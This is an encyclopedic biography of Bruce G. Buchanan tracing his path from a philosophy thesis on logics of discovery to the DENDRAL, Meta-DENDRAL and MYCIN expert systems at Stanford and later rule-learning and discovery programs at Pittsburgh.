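# Bruce G. Buchanan: from philosophy of science to artificial intelligence at Stanford and Pittsburgh

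## How did a philosopher of science come to work on artificial intelligence?

Bruce G. Buchanan (born 1940) trained as a philosopher and became one of the founders of expert systems, programs that solve problems in a narrow field using explicitly recorded knowledge from human specialists. At Stanford University he helped build DENDRAL, which proposes molecular structures to explain chemical measurements, and MYCIN, which advised on severe infections. He later held professorships at the University of Pittsburgh and was president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence.

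Buchanan earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics at Ohio Wesleyan University in 1961 and finished a doctorate in philosophy at Michigan State University in 1966, according to the IT History Society's *Bruce G. Buchanan* (2015). Stanford circulated his 210-page thesis, "Logics of Scientific Discovery", as an artificial intelligence memo in December 1966. *Artificial Intelligence Memos* (1980), a Stanford list of the series, mistakenly credits the thesis to Berkeley.

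### The dispute over a logic of discovery

A logic of discovery is a rational method for finding hypotheses rather than testing them. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discovery, logic of* (1998), early modern scientists such as Bacon, Descartes and Newton claimed to have step-by-step procedures for generating new truths, and they believed that producing a result by the right method also justified it. Later philosophers separated discovery from justification. In their view, it does not matter whether a chemist arrives at a structure for benzene in a dream or in the laboratory, as long as the structure holds up against the evidence. Hans Reichenbach called these the context of discovery and the context of justification, and for decades teachers told their students that the philosophy of science dealt only with justification.

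A year before Buchanan finished his doctorate, Hanson (1965) wrote in *The Idea of a Logic of Discovery* that philosophers had an "approved answer" to whether there is a logic of discovery, and that it was no. He first cited Karl Popper, who held that "there is no such thing as a logical method of having new ideas". Popper's own book is called *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, which differs from Buchanan's title by little more than a plural, but the logic it describes is a logic of testing.

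There were dissenters, among them the American logician Charles Sanders Peirce, who had argued for a third kind of inference besides deduction and induction, which he called abduction. Its first premise is that someone observes a surprising fact C, and its second is that C would be a matter of course if A were true. The conclusion is that there is reason to suspect that A is true. Critics reply that A already appears in the second premise, so the reasoner must have found the hypothesis before making the inference. Peirce's schema gives a reason to take A seriously but does not explain where A came from.

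The reply does not fully answer Norwood Russell Hanson's position, which Buchanan would later set beside Peirce's. Hanson thought that a scientist can have good reasons to expect a certain kind of hypothesis before having a particular one to test. After finding that Mars moves in an ellipse, for example, Kepler had reason to look for a non-circular orbit for Jupiter before working through the observations of Jupiter. Such reasons narrow the search without supplying the answer, and a computer can narrow a search in this way.

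Buchanan's thesis examines the concept of discovery and then the arguments about logics of discovery, notably those of Hanson and the British philosopher of science Stephen Toulmin. Most people understood a logic of discovery to be an algorithm for formulating hypotheses. Buchanan explored two weaker readings, in which it might be a set of criteria for judging whether a hypothesis is reasonable or a set of rational methods for formulating hypotheses. These methods need not amount to a mechanical procedure certain to succeed, and they come close to what programmers call heuristics, rules of thumb that usually help but sometimes fail.

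### Stanford

Two men at Stanford had come to the same question from other directions. Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist, arrived in 1959 to found a department in the medical school and had no plan to work with computers. *How DENDRAL Was Conceived and Born* (Lederberg, 1990) starts its chronology of the project with his college studies of logic and the "Leibniz dream", the old hope of settling questions by calculation, and includes his work for NASA on instruments for exploring Mars. In 1963 he met Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist then at Berkeley, who moved to Stanford early in 1965.

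Feigenbaum had learned about heuristics from Herbert Simon, who helped bring them into computing. In Nilsson's *Oral History of Edward Feigenbaum* (2007), Feigenbaum describes a class at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in January 1956 where Simon announced that he and Allen Newell had invented a thinking machine over Christmas. The machine was the Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program that Feigenbaum calls "essentially the first heuristic program".

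In April 1965 Feigenbaum and Richard Watson wrote an eight-page problem statement for a machine induction research project. They wanted to study how a machine might reason from observations to the claims that explain them, and they chose to try this in organic chemistry. Induction is one of the oldest topics in the philosophy of science, so Buchanan, who had recently finished a doctoral thesis on finding hypotheses, was a plausible recruit. He joined as a research associate in 1966, according to a timeline of Stanford computer science that the Jio Institute reproduces. Feigenbaum's papers contain a manuscript by Buchanan from the same year, *Logic of Scientific Inquiry* (1966). Judging by its title, it is either a version of the thesis or closely related to it. The archive files it under a report number of the Heuristic Programming Project.

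That project was Feigenbaum's research group, and it is easy to confuse with the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which John McCarthy and Les Earnest formed in 1966. The IT History Society calls Buchanan a key figure in the laboratory's development and names Feigenbaum's group only in the title of Buchanan's book on MYCIN. The confusion probably comes from the groups' shared series of memos, where Buchanan's papers appear among McCarthy's. The two groups had different ideas of what a program needs. McCarthy wanted a program that could hold everyday facts as sentences of formal logic and deduce what to do from them, and people around him worked on robot arms, television cameras and speech recognition. Feigenbaum's group took a single narrow field and tried to put its specialists' knowledge into the program.

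Expert systems came out of this second approach. An expert system typically stores its knowledge, often as if-then rules, separately from the code that draws conclusions from it, so its builders can correct or add a rule without rewriting the rest of the program.

Buchanan continued to use the vocabulary of philosophy of science in his work on artificial intelligence, as the titles in *Artificial Intelligence Memos* show. In a July 1968 memo, he and Georgia Sutherland described DENDRAL as a program for "generating explanatory hypotheses". In 1971 he, Feigenbaum and Lederberg called their work a study of "theory formation in science".

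### Discovery as exclusion

In October 1978 Buchanan brought the question back to philosophers with a paper called "Steps Toward Mechanizing Discovery", given at a University of Pittsburgh conference on the logic of diagnosis. He returned to the subject for the 1982 meeting of the Philosophy of Science Association. *Mechanizing the Search for Explanatory Hypotheses* (Buchanan 1983), the second paper, names Peirce and Hanson as the only people who had, until recently, publicly claimed that rational methods of discovery are possible. (Simon had joined them in 1973 with a reply to Popper.) Their case rested on historical examples, which "lack the convincingness of an existence proof".

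The claim that no rational method of discovery exists is universal, so one working method refutes it. A program is a method written out in full, which other people can run to see what it finds. Buchanan therefore proposed using programs as a laboratory for this philosophical question. From his own group, he cited DENDRAL and its companion Meta-DENDRAL, which inferred general chemical rules. He also cited outside programs, including one that recognized a hidden mineral deposit, one that looked for causal relationships in a large clinical database, and Pat Langley's BACON.3, which rediscovered laws of physics from data.

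On Buchanan's account, these programs systematically exclude hypotheses. A program starts from a space of possible ideas and discards nearly all of them by heuristic search. It generates candidate solutions step by step, using rules of thumb to eliminate whole classes of them early.

1. The builders fix a language in which they can write down every candidate. For molecules this is a language of atoms joined by bonds.
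2. A generator assembles candidates piece by piece, in an order that would in the end reach all of them.
3. At each stage the rules of thumb apply to the unfinished candidate. If it already conflicts with the data or with what specialists know, the program drops it, together with everything that could have grown out of it.
4. The program tests the finished candidates that remain against the evidence and ranks them.

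Most of the saving comes from the third step. Suppose a hypothesis consists of six choices with ten options each, so there are 10⁶ complete hypotheses. Rejecting one partial hypothesis after the second choice eliminates 10⁴ complete ones. If the rules leave three options open at each stage, the search ends with 3⁶ = 729 candidates, which a program can test one by one without building the other 999,271. Searching for chemical structures requires savings of this order. Ten carbon atoms and 22 hydrogen atoms can form 75 different structures, while 20 carbon atoms and 42 hydrogen atoms can form 366,319.

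This is rational in the sense that the builders wrote down a reason for each exclusion, which a critic can dispute. No one can offer such reasons for a lucky guess. Still, the method achieves less than Bacon promised. In the Pittsburgh paper, Buchanan openly gave up the search for rules that produce true hypotheses and asked instead for efficient rules that pick the reasonable candidates out of a suitable set. The methods in the later paper likewise "often lead to plausible hypotheses" but don't guarantee the correct one.

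### What the search takes for granted

A follower of Popper can answer that the program has no new ideas, because its builders put every hypothesis into the generator and the program only tests them. This is partly right. Heuristic search relies heavily on testing, but it tests incomplete hypotheses, which blurs Popper's distinction between having an idea and checking it. The builders also wrote a rule for generating the 366,319 structures rather than listing them, and the structure that survives may be one that no chemist had considered. If a graduate student proposed that structure, the supervisor would say that the student had found a hypothesis.

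A much older objection is more serious. Exclusion is a form of induction by elimination, which both Bacon and John Stuart Mill recommended. The argument runs as follows: either H₁ or H₂ or … or Hₙ is true; all but one are false; so the remaining one is true. The inference is valid, but it depends on the first premise, and critics have long asked how anyone could know that the list is complete.

For some problems, a program can generate every possible solution. DENDRAL's problem was one of these, because a molecule has a finite number of possible structures, given how many atoms of each element it contains and how many bonds each atom can form. Medical diagnosis can come close to this when physicians agree on a list of diseases, which may be why a conference on diagnosis was a good place to present the idea.

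But chemists had to discover the language of atoms and bonds. They worked out the notion of valence, the number of bonds that an atom can form, only in the 1850s. In 1820 nobody could have listed the possible structures of a molecule, or arrived at valence by ruling out hypotheses that chemists could then state. The same goes for gravitation and the electromagnetic field. Mill acknowledged that his methods, which find regularities among known factors, were little help in finding an unknown entity or force.

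BACON.3 is a partial exception, since it can add to its own vocabulary by defining new quantities as products and ratios of those it has. From measurements of a gas, it can define pressure times volume and find that the product matters, but it cannot then arrive at the idea that the gas consists of molecules. One could try to search through languages as well as hypotheses, and Buchanan moved in this direction in his later claims about creative programs. That search would need a way to write down possible languages and grounds for rejecting bad ones, and the critic could still ask whether the list of possible languages is complete.

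If a rule for rejecting hypotheses is wrong, the program may discard the true hypothesis early and never recover it, though the output will look as orderly as ever. Loosening the rules lowers this risk but leaves more hypotheses, perhaps more than anyone can test. The rules also bias the search toward what specialists currently believe, because specialists supply them. The search will therefore work best when the answer is of a familiar kind and worst when it would overturn one of the rules.

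Buchanan refused to promise the correct hypothesis, so his position allows for a bad rule. He was less explicit about missing concepts, but he recast the problem as picking candidates from a suitable set, which implies that someone must supply the set. Within that limit, his existence proof refutes the claim that rational methods cannot find hypotheses, but only for sciences that already have the concepts needed to state their answers.

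## What did he build at Stanford, and with whom?

### DENDRAL

A group built DENDRAL, the main example in Buchanan's case to the philosophers. Lederberg devised a notation for writing a molecule as a line of symbols, and an algorithm for listing every molecule that a given set of atoms can form. Feigenbaum contributed heuristic search. He also pressed the group to store its chemical knowledge as if-then rules, an idea he took from conversations with Allen Newell, as Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe recount in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of their 1984 book. Georgia Sutherland did much of the programming. Carl Djerassi, a Stanford chemist, contributed expertise in mass spectrometry. Buchanan worked with the chemists to put their knowledge into a form the program could use, and he took a leading part in the later attempt to make a program discover such knowledge.

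To identify an unknown sample, chemists bombard it with electrons in a mass spectrometer, which produces a mass spectrum, a record of the masses and relative amounts of the fragments. DENDRAL uses rules about fragmentation to infer what the molecule must or cannot contain. It then generates structures that meet those constraints, predicts how each would break up, and compares the predictions with the real spectrum.

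CONGEN, short for "constrained generator", generates the possible structures of a molecule. A chemist enters the molecule's formula, any groups of atoms it must contain, and any features it cannot have. The program treats each known group as one large atom with a few free bonds, joins the pieces in every permitted way, and then puts the details of the groups back.

The hard part is doing this without repeats. With three carbon atoms, eight hydrogens and an oxygen, for example, a program that ignored symmetry could attach the oxygen, with one hydrogen, to the first, second or third carbon in a chain and count three alcohols. But the first and third are the same molecule read from opposite ends. CONGEN finds a skeleton's symmetries before attaching anything to it, and uses only one position from each equivalent set. That leaves two alcohols. Placing the oxygen between two carbons gives one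 ether, so the full list has three structures.

For larger molecules such a list can run to hundreds of thousands of structures, as it does for a hydrocarbon with 20 carbon atoms, but constraints shorten it. Buchanan's worked example is a steroid with the formula C₁₈H₂₄O₂. A molecule with 18 carbons and no rings or double bonds would have 38 hydrogens, so one with 24 must have seven rings or double bonds in all, four of which are the steroid's rings. Buchanan's constraints leave two candidates, which a heuristic then ranks. If the constraints are right, one of the two must be the answer, though the heuristic may rank the wrong one first.

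In *DENDRAL* (1993), Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues called the program the first expert system for scientific hypothesis formation. Newell, in his *Foreword* to the 1984 book, more cautiously saw it as a precursor that began as an investigation of scientific induction and became an expert system only as people came to see it that way. That order fits Buchanan's own path from his thesis.

### Meta-DENDRAL

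DENDRAL could use a rule about fragmentation only if a chemist had already worked it out. In *A Heuristic Programming Study of Theory Formation in Science* (1971), Buchanan, Feigenbaum and Lederberg proposed a companion program that would find the rules. It would take as input a set of molecules with known structures, together with their spectra. They published the design before finishing the program, hoping for criticism.

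Meta-DENDRAL first looks for an explanation of each spectrum separately. It simulates breaking the known molecule at every bond, then breaking the pieces again, and allows hydrogen atoms to move between pieces. The number of possible sequences of breaks soon becomes enormous, so the program abandons a sequence when a fragment's mass is missing from the spectrum. This can rule out a correct sequence, because a real fragment can break up again before the instrument records it. When two sequences explain the same peak, the program chooses the one with fewer steps.

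In one example, the molecule was a chain of six carbon atoms and one sulfur atom, with the sulfur in third place, and the program found thirteen explanations for eleven peaks. The peak at mass 103 had two explanations, because the molecule could have lost a carbon from either end. One spectrum cannot show which end lost the carbon, but comparing many related molecules may. If breaks near the sulfur explain peaks across many of these molecules, and breaks at the far end do not, the program has found a regularity.

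In words, the resulting rule might be that if a carbon atom is bonded to sulfur on one side and to a second carbon on the other, the bond between the two carbons tends to break. Chemists call this alpha cleavage, and Buchanan and colleagues gave rules of this type as their example of what the program should discover. The last stage combines the regularities into a consistent theory with no unnecessary rules.

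In 1976 Buchanan, Djerassi and others published rules from Meta-DENDRAL in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society*, including new rules for ketoandrostanes, a family of steroids. The new rules are better evidence that the program could find rules itself than textbook rules would have been, because its builders could not have written in answers they did not know. The builders did supply the vocabulary of atoms, bonds and breakages. They acknowledged this in 1971 and added that a higher-level program ought to discover such concepts itself.

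### MYCIN

MYCIN grew out of Stanley Cohen's work on a system that warned of dangerous interactions between prescribed drugs. Cohen, chief of clinical pharmacology at Stanford's medical school, asked Buchanan to take part and had just hired Shortliffe, a medical student who had discovered artificial intelligence in a computer science course. After six months they began to discuss a similar monitor for antibiotics. They had reason to think physicians needed one. In a 1972 hospital study by Roberts and Visconti, cited in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a panel of experts reviewed the treatment of 340 patients on antimicrobial drugs and judged 13% of the treatments rational and 66% clearly irrational.

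A monitor would have needed data from three Stanford computers and a specialist's knowledge to judge a prescription. The group decided instead to build a consultant, a program that questions a physician at a terminal and then recommends treatment. This spared them from linking the three computers, but the lack of a link caused them problems later.

Shortliffe took the medical knowledge from Cohen and Stanton Axline, an infectious disease physician, and the ideas about artificial intelligence from Buchanan and Cordell Green. They first considered storing the knowledge as a network of linked facts, but Cohen and Axline found rules easier to understand and criticize. At each meeting, Shortliffe could also show the two physicians the effects of the rules they had just stated. He described the program in his 1974 dissertation, which Buchanan, Cohen and others supervised. Axline proposed the name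 MYCIN, from a common ending in the names of antibiotics.

The medical problem is one of acting before the facts are in. A laboratory usually needs 24 to 48 hours or more to identify an organism, and a very sick patient can't wait that long. The physician has to choose drugs that cover the likeliest and most dangerous possibilities. MYCIN had 120 organisms on its list and eventually about 500 rules. One of them, as it appears in a simplified version of the program written for teaching, is:

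- If the culture came from the blood, the organism is rod-shaped and gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), and the patient has serious burns,
- then there is weakly suggestive evidence (0.4) that the organism is *Pseudomonas*.

MYCIN starts from a goal and works backward. To identify the organism, it collects the rules whose conclusions concern its identity, including this one, and checks their conditions one by one. If other rules can establish a condition, that condition becomes a new goal. Otherwise the program asks the physician. Once a condition fails, the program drops the rule and asks no more questions for it, so the questions tend to stay on one subject at a time.

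The same procedure gave the program a simple way to explain itself. A physician who typed WHY in response to a question about burns would see the *Pseudomonas* rule, because that rule had prompted the question. A second WHY showed the rule that needed the organism's identity, and so on up the chain. HOW traced the chain in the other direction to show which rules had led to a conclusion. In *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977) argued that experts and people seeking advice will accept a program more readily if it can explain itself.

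These explanations were only as good as the rules. If a specialist had compressed a chain of causes into one step, the physician saw only that step and could not ask for the theory behind it. The group discovered how much was missing when William Clancey built GUIDON, a tutoring program that used MYCIN's rules. Contrary to the group's assumption, knowledge good enough for expert advice was not good enough for teaching, because students had no model of the disease with which to connect hundreds of separate rules.

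### Certainty factors

DENDRAL's rules had been all-or-nothing, but Cohen and Axline used phrases such as "lends credence to", and MYCIN needed a way to add up evidence of that sort. Buchanan and two members of Shortliffe's thesis committee, Patrick Suppes and Byron Brown, urged him to work out a formal account of the numbers instead of improvising a method. The result was the certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 that shows how strongly the evidence counts against or for a conclusion. The experts estimated how much more strongly they would believe a rule's conclusion after learning that its conditions held, and did not have to supply the probability of a disease.

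When two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors x and y, the combined factor is

x + y(1 − x).

With 0.6 and 0.4, this is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76. The first rule leaves a gap of 0.4 between its factor and certainty, and the second closes 40% of that gap. The order of the rules makes no difference. But small pieces of evidence add up, and ten rules at 0.2 each give 0.89. The formula gives the same result whether these are ten separate findings or one finding that ten rules describe in different ways.

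Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, showed that much of the scheme was ordinary probability theory with unstated independence assumptions. Suppose that one patient in 11 has a disease, and that a finding supports it with a factor of 0.7. By Shortliffe and Buchanan's definition, this raises the probability from 1/11 to 8/11, an eightfold increase. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a second finding can multiply it by at most 11/8. If the findings are independent in the way the formula requires, the second can have a factor of no more than about 0.04. An expert writing a rule for the second finding would not know this limit and might well enter 0.5.

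Adams also found that certainty factors can rank hypotheses in the wrong order. If evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9 and of another from 0.2 to 0.8, their factors are 0.5 and 0.75, so the less probable hypothesis gets the higher factor.

David Heckerman (1985) took the criticism further in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, where he proved that the original definition was inconsistent with the formulas for combining factors. In *The Certainty Factor Model* he argued that the scheme sometimes makes stronger independence assumptions than the simple Bayesian method it was meant to improve on. He traced the trouble to modularity, the feature that made MYCIN's rules easy to add and change. A rule of logic holds whatever else is true, but the weight of evidence depends on what one already knows. Heckerman recommended belief networks, diagrams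 of probabilities that make such dependencies explicit.

The Stanford group already knew about some of these problems. In February 1976 Buchanan wrote to his colleagues of "my uneasiness with the CF model, which we all know needs improving". Shortliffe had set out several of the same objections in an internal memo a month earlier, along with five alternative models. The group adopted none of the alternatives, partly for lack of time but mostly because the program was performing well.

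They based their public reply on that performance. In *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, Buchanan and Shortliffe pointed out that MYCIN's chains of inference were short and that it had to find a group of leading candidates, not the single best one. They also reported an experiment by Clancey and Gregory Cooper, who rounded the certainty factors in the rules more and more coarsely and ran ten meningitis cases each time. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1 (and the matching negative values), the list of organisms changed in nine cases, but the recommended treatment changed in only three.

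This stability is a good answer to the worry that a number might be slightly wrong, such as a 0.7 that should have been a 0.8. It is a weaker answer to Adams's objection, which concerns how the numbers are combined, and it came partly from medicine, since one drug often works against many organisms. Adams accepted that MYCIN worked but doubted that the scheme would do as well in other fields. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the 1984 book, Buchanan and Shortliffe conceded that their theoretical justification had been "flawed". The numbers had mixed the likelihood of an infection with the danger of leaving it untreated, and Buchanan and Shortliffe now preferred to call the scheme a set of heuristics.

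### The comparison with physicians

The evidence for MYCIN's performance comes mainly from a study that Buchanan and eight colleagues published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, which hid the prescribers' identities. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes the group's earlier unblinded test on blood infections, whose results were hard to interpret.

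A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from the records of a county hospital. MYCIN, five Stanford infectious disease specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatments the patients had actually received were the tenth set. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing that a computer had produced some of them. A prescription counted as acceptable if the evaluator thought it equivalent to his own choice or a reasonable alternative.

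| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most evaluators, out of 10 | Cases in which treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
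| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but only two ratings ahead of the best specialist, so the study is better evidence of equality than of superiority. The specialists averaged 55.5%, which shows how much experts disagree about hard cases. In the three cases where MYCIN's treatment lacked majority approval, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and many evaluators wanted a different or additional drug. The county hospital's physicians also covered every treatable organism, but they did so by prescribing heavily, giving two or three drugs in six cases where one or none would have been enough.

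Yu and colleagues acknowledged that ten cases was a small number, though the evaluators could hardly have been asked to rate many more. The study also tested choices made from tidy summaries, not use by busy physicians, for whom MYCIN had serious problems. A consultation required typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, many about results already stored on other computers in the same building. Physicians could not enter an important fact until the program asked about it. The program ran only on expensive research machines, and it covered too few infections to be worth the cost.

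The group had planned to try MYCIN on the wards but never did, and it stopped work on the infectious disease rules in 1978. Buchanan and Shortliffe wrote in *Major Lessons from This Work* that they had expected a proven need and a high-performing program to be enough, and that "in retrospect, that was naive". The physicians they saw every day were specialists at a teaching hospital, who were the least likely to want such help. When Shortliffe later built ONCOCIN, a program for managing cancer treatment, he designed it around a form that physicians already filled in.

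### EMYCIN, the book and the money

Because the group had kept MYCIN's medical rules separate from its general machinery, William van Melle could remove the rules and keep the rest as EMYCIN, or "essential MYCIN", a shell into which other specialists could put their own knowledge. The resulting systems included PUFF, which interpreted tests of lung function, and SACON, which advised engineers on the analysis of structures. EMYCIN suited problems in which a program weighs a fixed set of data and chooses from a list of known answers. It was poorly suited to planning, or to a patient whose condition changed by the hour. Even the part of MYCIN that put together a combination of drugs had needed special code.

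Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) collected a decade of this work in the 754-page *Rule-Based Expert Systems*. They edited the earlier papers heavily, added new chapters, and included a shortened version of Adams's criticism. In their *Preface* they called artificial intelligence "largely an experimental science", with programs as its experiments. Buchanan had told the philosophers something close to this a year earlier. The book includes failures such as the tutoring result, and the editors admitted that they had often recognized only afterwards which hypothesis a program had tested.

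Both defense and health agencies paid for the research. The Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Defense Department's research arm, funded the 1971 work on Meta-DENDRAL. In 1969 Congress had restricted the department to research with a direct military purpose, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) took on a larger share of the Stanford work over the next few years. From 1973 the NIH paid for SUMEX-AIM, a computer at the medical school that served DENDRAL, MYCIN and medical projects around the country. Its director, Thomas Rindfleisch, writes in his history *SUMEX-AIM Resource* that it was then the only machine on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, outside the Defense Department's own network of sites.

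MYCIN's funding, however, shifted from medicine to computing. The NIH supported the project for its first three years, but the health agencies wanted a program that was ready for hospitals, and no agency would pay for medical and computing research together. Buchanan and Shortliffe split the work into separate proposals. Only the computing work was funded, by the National Science Foundation, the Office of Naval Research and the Defense Department's research agency, and that money supported the development of EMYCIN and GUIDON.

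## What did he do at Pittsburgh and in the wider profession?

Buchanan left Stanford for the University of Pittsburgh in the late 1980s. The exact date and his reasons are unclear, but he listed Pittsburgh's computer science department as his address in *Computational Science*, a short column for *The Scientist* that recommends a then-recent article from the winter of 1988. A 1992 university notice also lists him on the faculty of Pittsburgh's Intelligent Systems Program, alongside teachers from law, neurology, psychology and linguistics.

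On *Bruce Buchanan's Home Page*, which dates from the mid-1990s or later, he describes himself as a professor of computer science, philosophy and medicine. He had therefore returned, at least in title, to philosophy, the field of his doctorate. He also co-directed the Keck Center for Advanced Training in Computational Biology. He became a University Professor and had retired by late 2005. Pittsburgh's School of Computing and Information lists him as professor emeritus.

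### What physicians ask

At Pittsburgh, Buchanan helped study the questions that physicians ask at work. For *Physicians' Information Needs* (Osheroff, Forsythe, Buchanan and colleagues, 1991), an anthropologist observed rounds, morning meetings and an interns' clinic in the general medicine service of a university hospital. The team analyzed 519 requests for information that 24 physicians and medical students made about roughly 90 patients during 17 hours of observation. After removing requests that were not strictly clinical, the team had 454 questions, about five per patient.

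Of these, 337 (74%) concerned a patient's care. The researchers sorted them by where an answer might come from, with a slight overlap between the groups:

- 175 (52%) asked for a fact that could have been in the patient's medical record.
- 77 (23%) were ones that a library, a textbook, a journal or the MEDLINE database of medical articles might answer.
- 88 (26%) required someone to combine facts about the patient with medical knowledge.

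MYCIN had been designed for questions that combine facts about a patient with medical knowledge, but only a quarter of the questions were of this kind. More than half were requests for facts about the patient, which physicians had been required to type into MYCIN.

The results may not hold for other physicians, because people at a teaching hospital ask some questions in order to teach or learn. An observer also hears only the questions people ask aloud. Osheroff and colleagues acknowledged that physicians have needs they do not recognize, but their counts could not include these.

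### Learning rules from data

Buchanan's research moved toward machine learning. Interviewing specialists for rules was slow and yielded only what they knew and could put into words. His group at Pittsburgh developed RL (Rule Learner) to find rules in data, as Meta-DENDRAL had done in chemistry. In 1993 he and David Wilkins published a collection of papers on acquiring knowledge from experts and learning it from data.

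RL starts with a table of past cases whose outcomes are known and looks for rules that predict a case's class from its features. It uses heuristic search again, this time on rules instead of molecules, beginning with very general rules and adding one condition at a time to the most promising ones. Suppose the user wants every rule to cover at least 50 past patients, but only 40 in the table are under 23. Adding conditions can't increase that number, so RL can discard every rule that includes "under 23" without examining the longer versions.

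Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, used RL to look for pneumonia patients whom physicians could safely treat at home. Their data covered 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Medical researchers chose 47 findings that might help predict death and that an emergency physician would normally have. RL learned from 9,847 of the patients, and the researchers kept the other 4,352 for testing. One of its rules rated patients under 23 with a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5 as low risk. Another rated patients with a systolic blood pressure below 60 as high risk.

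The share of correct predictions, the usual measure of success, was a poor guide here. About 90% of the patients survived, so a program could be right about 90% of the time by calling everyone low risk. The researchers therefore set a larger penalty for rating a patient who died as low risk than for rating a survivor as high risk.

RL first generated a large set of plausible rules, and a second program, Optimizer, selected from them. Optimizer started with the strongest rule and added others one by one, giving extra weight to patients misclassified by the rules chosen so far. It then kept only the rules up to the point in the list where the total penalty for errors on the training cases was lowest. When rules gave conflicting predictions for a patient, Optimizer added up the strengths of the rules on each side. It rated the patient as high risk if the totals were equal or no rule applied.

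The researchers repeated the selection with different costs. The table gives four of the results for the 4,352 test patients.

| Cost of rating a patient who died as low risk, relative to the opposite error | Patients rated low risk | Deaths among them | Correct predictions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,305 | 422 (9.8%) | 89.9% |
| 10 | 2,926 | 88 (3.0%) | 73.6% |
| 30 | 1,521 | 15 (1.0%) | 44.6% |
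| 80 | 287 | 1 (0.3%) | 16.9% |

When both kinds of error counted equally, the rules rated 422 of the 451 patients who died as low risk. The clinicians on the project wanted a death rate of about 1% in the low-risk group, and they could get this by counting a death rated as low risk as 30 times as bad as a survivor rated as high risk. The rules then rated 35% of the patients as low risk. They were wrong more often than right, but almost all their errors were survivors rated as high risk. The 1% figure is uncertain because it is based on only 15 deaths, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 1.6%.

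A larger problem was that every patient in the data had been hospitalized. RL could learn who survived with hospital treatment, but the physicians needed to know who would survive without it. Richard Caruana, who worked on the same project, later recalled that a rule learner had found that asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Hospitals were sending such patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment helped them survive. A physician who followed the rule might have sent them home. The researchers could catch the mistake because they could read the rule. Ambrosino and colleagues recognized the general problem and planned to test their chosen model on data that included outpatients.

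RL did not clearly predict better than other methods. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997), which Buchanan also worked on, compared eight methods on the same patients, including RL with Optimizer, a neural network and logistic regression (a standard statistical technique). When the methods selected the same share of patients as likely survivors, anywhere from 10% to 60%, their error rates were within one percentage point. At 30%, every method had an error rate below 1.5%. One percentage point can matter when errors are this rare, but the models differed more in how many findings they used. Cooper and colleagues thought that number might decide which models could become paper guidelines.

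Learning from data still required experts to choose the 47 findings, decide which errors were worse, and notice that hospital treatment had affected the results.

### HAMB

RL needed a person to decide what to predict. Gary Livingston, a doctoral student at Pittsburgh, worked with Buchanan on HAMB ("Heuristic, Autonomous, Model-Builder"), a program that could choose its own questions. *Autonomous Discovery in Empirical Domains* (Livingston and Buchanan, 1999) adapts the design of Doug Lenat's AM, a program that explored mathematics for interesting concepts, to experimental data.

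HAMB keeps a list of tasks it could perform, such as looking for rules about a particular property. In his dissertation, *A Framework for Autonomous Knowledge Discovery from Databases*, Livingston (2001) explains how HAMB ranks them. A task scores higher if the things it concerns look interesting and there are strong reasons for doing it. HAMB carries out a highly ranked task, inspects the results, and uses them to propose more tasks.

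They tried HAMB on records of successful and failed attempts to grow protein crystals. Biologists need these crystals to work out a protein's structure with X-rays, but it is hard to know which conditions will produce them. At one point HAMB had generated more than 8,000 plausible conjectures, and the project's crystallographer was unwilling to read them all. Livingston gave the program general criteria for what is interesting in science, such as exceptions to a pattern and properties that explain a great deal. HAMB used these to select 219 conjectures, and the crystallographer judged about three quarters of them interesting, though some were already known.

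This shows that HAMB could reduce its output to a list that a working scientist would read and mostly find worthwhile. But the only judge was a collaborator on the project, not a blinded outsider like MYCIN's evaluators, and other crystallographers might have disagreed. An interesting conjecture may also be false, and only further experiments could show whether it is true.

The figure also does not show how well the criteria worked, because it covers only the conjectures that HAMB selected. The crystallographer might have found three quarters of a random sample from the 8,000 just as interesting, and then the criteria would have made the list shorter but no better. Mixing some rejected conjectures into the list, without telling the crystallographer which they were, would have tested this.

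In *Toward Automated Discovery in the Biological Sciences* (2004), Buchanan and Livingston reported that the reasons for tasks and the estimates of interest, which HAMB used to choose tasks, each improved its performance. They also tried the program on data about rehabilitation patients. They remained fairly cautious about how independently it could work. Livingston had concluded in 2001 that fully autonomous discovery programs "may be feasible", and the 2004 article presents the design as one for "semiautonomous" systems.

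### The American Association for Artificial Intelligence

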